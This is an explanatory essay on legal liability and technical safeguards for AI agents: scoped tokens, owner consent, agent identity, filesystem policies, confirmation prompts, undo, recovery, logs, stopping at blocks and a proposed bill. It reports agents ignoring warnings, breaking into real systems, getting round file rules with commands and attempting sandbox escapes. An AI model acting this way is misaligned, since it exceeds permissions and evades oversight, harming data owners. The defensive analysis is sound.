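Anyone who holds a plain token can use it, as with a key. NIST recommends an extension that ties the token to a secret only the agent has, so a stolen copy is useless. Another extension replaces broad scopes with detailed requests, which could name a single set of invoices. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

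It is harder to decide how narrow the scope should be. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable in advance.

In law, a narrow token is mainly proof of what the account holder approved and when. Under the Computer Misuse Act, authorization depends on whether the owner consented to access "of the kind in question", and a scope of "read invoices" comes close to defining that kind. In the United States, a purpose limit in an email probably does not make access unauthorized after *Van Buren*, but a service that rejects requests outside the token's scope has put up a technical gate. The token can also be evidence against the firm. If the client had issued one for invoices and the agent used an old saved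 password instead, the firm could hardly argue that the password carried wider permission.

### Consent from the right person

OAuth protects the client in this example because the client personally clicks "approve". If the bookkeeper went through the same steps with the client's password, the service would issue an identical token and record that the client's account had approved it, even though the client had not agreed to anything.

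The shared folder raises the same problem. When the bookkeeper approves the agent's access to the firm's drive, the agent can reach every folder the bookkeeper can edit, including the client's. The token accurately records what the bookkeeper can do, but neither the bookkeeper nor the token can supply the client's consent to a deletion. Under *Thomas*, a court would look for the owner's permission for that particular damage.

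Only the client can provide the missing fact, so the firm cannot fix this through better engineering. A sentence in the engagement letter would help more. It might say that the firm may use an agent to sort copies of the client's records but not to delete or overwrite the originals. The firm could then limit the agent's technical permissions to what the letter allows.

### An identity of its own

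When an agent signs in as the bookkeeper, the access records show only the bookkeeper. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to their operator's identity. A client could then see that an agent had opened its folder on the bookkeeper's behalf, and could block the agent without blocking the bookkeeper.

Whether an agent identifies itself matters most when a site's owner wants to withdraw permission. Under *Power Ventures*, a company that connects to a site after a clear refusal has little defense, and an agent with its own name is much easier to refuse. Identifying an agent is therefore a legal risk for its deployer, but disguising it is a greater risk, because a court could infer that the company knew the agent was unwelcome. If a labeled agent has visited a site for months without complaint, its deployer can at least argue that the owner accepted the visits.

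Booth and colleagues' first standards project covers the easier half of the problem, agents inside an organization. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, though these are the agents that other people's systems have to deal with. NIST concedes that businesses may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that bind an agent to its user. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series in October.

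Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would give agents a reason to identify themselves. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the bill would guarantee access to certain large platforms, create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, and require agents to make their valid authorization clear to the websites they visit. But a user's authorization would not show that the website's owner had agreed to a particular change.

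### Limits enforced outside the model

Replit's agent acted against eleven warnings from Jason Lemkin, which shows why a firm should not rely on a model to enforce its own limits. Software outside the model can block an action regardless of the model's output, but it has to check for the right conditions.

Many existing safeguards block one way of accessing or deleting a file but leave others open. In 77 of the 290 reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a tool's rules covered its built-in functions for reading and editing files but not the commands the agent could type. An agent that could not open a file with those functions opened it with a command instead. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's wording but not its effect. Blocking the usual delete command, for instance, leaves many other ways to delete a file.

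The paper proposes attaching the rule to the file. Its experimental filesystem, YoloFS, gives each folder one of five policies: allow everything, allow reading only, deny everything, ask before any access, or ask before any change. The policy applies whichever command the agent uses, and the agent cannot alter it. The firm could make the client's folder read-only for the agent while still letting the bookkeeper edit it.

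After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic began asking outside testers to write down the permitted targets and actions for each exercise. The testers also give this text to a separate monitor, which ends the run if the agent goes beyond those limits. Anthropic also advises phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still apply if the network is misconfigured. A model told that it has no access may conclude that a real website is part of the simulation.

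In the same guidance, Anthropic tells testers to confirm that a task is possible, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. The advice was written for cybersecurity tests, but it also applies to office work. An agent told to halve the cost of a storage drive with few files to delete may look for savings elsewhere, such as in a client's paid backups.

Limits enforced outside the agent mostly help to show reasonable care. A written scope also helps to show that nobody intended what happened. But if a firm writes "do not touch client folders" and still leaves the agent able to empty them, a claimant who needs to prove recklessness can use that instruction as evidence that the firm saw the risk.

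### Asking before irreversible acts

According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the built-in editing functions of the coding tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot ask the user's permission before changing files in the current project, while those of Codex, OpenCode and Cursor do not. For files outside the project, Claude Code asks permission and Gemini CLI refuses to make the change.

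The researchers measured what these choices cost. They gave each tool 112 small jobs, such as copying or deleting a single file, and counted how often the tool needed a person to respond:

| Tool | Jobs completed | Responses needed per job |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Gemini CLI interrupted users most often and completed the fewest tasks, mainly because its policy blocked access to files outside the project. A real session can involve hundreds of operations, so even one prompt per operation soon becomes a burden.

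The figures do not show whether prompts prevent mistakes, because a program answered every one with "allow". Real users often approve almost everything too, or turn the prompts off. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the tired owner accepts one. Prompts can also be hard to judge. In the tests, Codex wrapped a simple text replacement in a script with error handling and checks, and one of its commands was 330 characters long.

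Confirming an agent's action changes the user's state of mind, and so the legal position. Suppose a bookkeeper clicks "yes" on a prompt stating that the agent will delete 214 files from a client's folder. The bookkeeper now intends the deletion, which could supply the intent that a trespass claim needs, even if the bookkeeper believed that the firm owned the folder. Clicking without reading would be careless rather than intentional, but the bookkeeper's firm would have trouble proving that its own employee had not read the prompt. If the prompt showed only an obscure command, the approval is much weaker evidence about the bookkeeper and somewhat stronger evidence about whoever chose the tool.

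So clear prompts expose the user to more liability than vague ones. This is no reason to prefer vague prompts, because a clear prompt also gives the bookkeeper a real chance to save the folder.

Sending fewer prompts, and sending them to the person whose permission counts, would be better still. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. The firm could email the client a list of the files it proposes to remove and wait for a reply. The bookkeeper can't give the client's permission, however many prompts they approve.

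### Staging and undo

YoloFS tries to make agents' changes reversible, whereas researchers once hoped to use impact penalties to make agents avoid irreversible changes. It keeps everything the agent writes in a holding area. The agent sees the files as if it had changed them, but the originals stay unchanged until the user reviews a list of changes and commits them. After every command, YoloFS also saves a snapshot and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state by itself. Because reading can't be undone, YoloFS asks for permission before the agent reads sensitive files.

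To test this, the researchers built 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but mistook them for the intended result, though the user could still reject them. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and larger ones would give an agent more changes to sift through.

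The three failures are the cases most like the client's folder. In one, a script copied files to a new location and deleted the originals, and the agent regarded this as normal. Deleting a folder during a cleanup also looks normal, so the agent would probably leave the bookkeeper to catch that mistake in a list of several hundred moves and deletions.

Until the bookkeeper commits the changes, the client has suffered no damage or loss to sue over. Afterward, the review screen becomes evidence, much as a confirmation does. YoloFS also covers only files that the agent reaches through its filesystem, so it cannot hold back a request to a portal or a change to a cloud account's settings.

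### Repairing harm that has already happened

These safeguards will not prevent all harm. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) present BackBench, a test of 50 tasks on a Linux desktop in which the agent starts after something has gone wrong. The tasks cover lost or corrupted data, blocked access, financial harm, security failures and deliberate misuse. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To recover well, the agent should remove the message, check who can still open the file and tell the people concerned.

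The researchers first asked people to compare written recovery plans, and collected 1,130 judgments. On the whole, people preferred quick plans aimed at the immediate problem to thorough ones. The researchers then trained a small model on those judgments and used it to choose among ten plans that an agent had proposed. Human reviewers compared the results with those of the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, working without help:

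| How the agent chose its plan | Estimated chance that reviewers prefer it to the unaided agent |
|---|---|
| Model trained on human judgments | 67% |
| Another AI model applying a written list of criteria | 61% |

These results measure people's preferences, so they don't show how often an agent repaired the harm. The tests also assumed that something had already detected the harm, but agents often fail to detect it. People disagreed considerably about what counts as a good recovery. Two people judging the same plans agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, with a score of 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

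Quick fixes may suit a user who wants to get back to work, but the owner of the data may care more about a full restoration and an honest account of what happened. The people in the study judged invented situations rather than their own lost records, so their answers are a poor guide to what a client would want.

Recovering data mainly affects the size of the loss. Reasonable restoration costs count toward the CFAA's $5,000 minimum, so deleting a folder that can be restored in a minute may never support a federal claim. But restoring the data does not cancel an offense that is already complete.

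An attempted repair can also make matters worse. If the agent goes back into the client's cloud account to switch the backups on again, it makes a second unapproved entry and may overwrite records the client needs to find out what happened. On somebody else's system, the agent should stop and the firm should call the client. Li and colleagues add that some harm is irreversible, and that a developer with a good recovery system might invest less in prevention.

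### Logs and notice

Booth and colleagues ask how agents could keep tamper-proof logs that connect each action to the agent and to the human who authorized it. The log has to be out of the agent's reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that Git, a tool programmers commonly use to track changes, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. YoloFS keeps a record even of changes the agent has reversed.

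Logs bear on nearly every legal question here. They can show that the client approved a change, that the agent's requests were too few to slow the portal, or that a file disappeared before the agent connected. They can also be evidence against the firm. Suppose a monitor reported on Monday that the agent had tried to empty a client's folder, a manager dismissed the alert, and on Wednesday the folder was gone. A claimant could easily prove carelessness, and a prosecutor could argue that the manager knowingly ran the risk.

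Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those warnings did not concern any particular break-in, but a claimant's lawyer would still want them as evidence.

A firm that sets up more alerts than its staff can read is building up evidence against itself. Keeping no logs is also risky, since a court may draw inferences against a company that cannot produce any. It is better to make sure that somebody reads the alerts and has the authority to act on them.

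Prompt notice to the owner limits the loss, because old backups get overwritten and an owner who hears late may have nothing left to restore. Among the reports where the researchers could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed. Those users were mostly at their own machines, and an outside owner who does not know an agent has been at work is less likely to look. The law may also require notice if the deleted folder held payroll records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats accidental loss of personal data as a breach, and a firm that handles the data on a client's behalf must tell the client without undue delay.

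### Stopping at a block

NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may exploit a security flaw or find a forgotten credential. A further safeguard is to require the agent to stop at a barrier instead of looking for a way around it. Anthropic wants outside testers, before they run a cybersecurity test, to have the model try to escape the sealed test environment under close supervision, with an instruction to stop and report if it succeeds. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, a classifier now blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

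Requiring agents to stop at barriers fits the law well, since Bidder's Edge and Power Ventures both got into legal trouble partly because they worked around a block. Stopping at a refused login, rather than trying another password, also gives the user time to find out whether the owner meant to refuse access. However, if a developer publishes such a rule and one of its agents then circumvents a barrier, a claimant could cite the rule as the company's own view of what care requires.

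One objection is that an agent that keeps stopping is useless. Pages time out, buttons move and files lock for a few seconds, and a user who has to deal with each of these might as well do the job themselves. Annoyed users also turn off the protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user who turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In the SEAM tests, several of the safest configurations failed many harmless tasks.

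But an agent does not have to treat every obstacle as a refusal. It can retry after a timeout without evading anyone's decision, whereas a rejected password, a permission error or a notice barring agents may reflect a deliberate decision to keep it out. Codex and YoloFS both interrupted the user only at such boundaries, and they completed nearly all of the routine jobs. Those jobs were simple, so stopping at these boundaries could disrupt longer work more. Still, the results suggest that where an agent stops matters more than how cautious it is in general.

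The agent also has to stop when a system's owner refuses it access, even if its user tells it to continue. If the client's portal blocks the agent and the bookkeeper types "try another way", the client has still refused. The bookkeeper's message only adds written proof that the bookkeeper knew about the refusal.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

A bill in Congress would turn several of these measures into national standards. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), NIST would have to write standards and guidelines that help organizations to:

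- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems;
- verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft and for behavior outside their approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) adds that NIST would have a year to produce the standards, which would cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build them into how they buy and use agents.

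As described, the bill does not change who is liable for a side effect. It could still influence negligence cases, because courts often look at published standards, including voluntary ones, when deciding what a careful firm would have done. It would also make it easier for system owners to spot agents brought in by a supplier or an employee. For example, the bookkeeper's client could use an inventory to find the firm's agent in the client's cloud account. An inventory would help less with the shared folder if that folder is on the firm's drive, which the client cannot monitor.

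The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products and stand to gain from such requirements. The standards could still be a good idea, but NIST would have to check that a small accounting firm could afford to follow them.

### The bookkeeper's agent with new permissions

Suppose the firm starts again and gives the agent its own account on the shared drive, where it can sort and delete the firm's files but only read the client's. The bookkeeper removes the client's password from the browser, and the client approves a token for reading invoices. Files the agent deletes stay in a holding area until the end of the day.

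| Act | What now stands in the way | Could it still happen? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Deleting the client's folder | The agent can only read the folder | Only if somebody at the firm loosens the rule |
| (b) Switching off the client's backups | The token covers invoices and nothing else | Not with this token |
| (c) Slowing the client's portal | Nothing | Yes |

Act (c) is still possible because a token limits what an agent may read but not how often. Thousands of requests for invoices would all be within the token's scope, and if the portal's pages are public, the agent needs no token at all. The firm has to prevent this separately, by capping the agent's requests per minute or blocking its access to the portal during a cleanup. A cap would also help the firm in court, since it is a simple precaution against a foreseeable harm.

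One drawback of the new arrangement is that duplicates stay in the client's folder until the bookkeeper deals with them by hand. If the firm wants the agent to correct the client's records too, it has to let the agent write to the folder, and the agent could then destroy a file's contents by overwriting them, even if it can't delete files. In that case, the firm should keep a copy of the originals and ask the client to approve the changes. Some cloud services don't offer a permission as narrow as "read invoices". With those services, the client could email the invoices to the firm instead.

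Act (b) could still happen if the agent found a client's password. Small firms sometimes keep their clients' passwords in a spreadsheet, and an agent sorting the shared drive might open it. The agent could then sign in as the client, and the token would offer no protection. The firm should move the spreadsheet somewhere the agent cannot read before letting the agent work on the drive.
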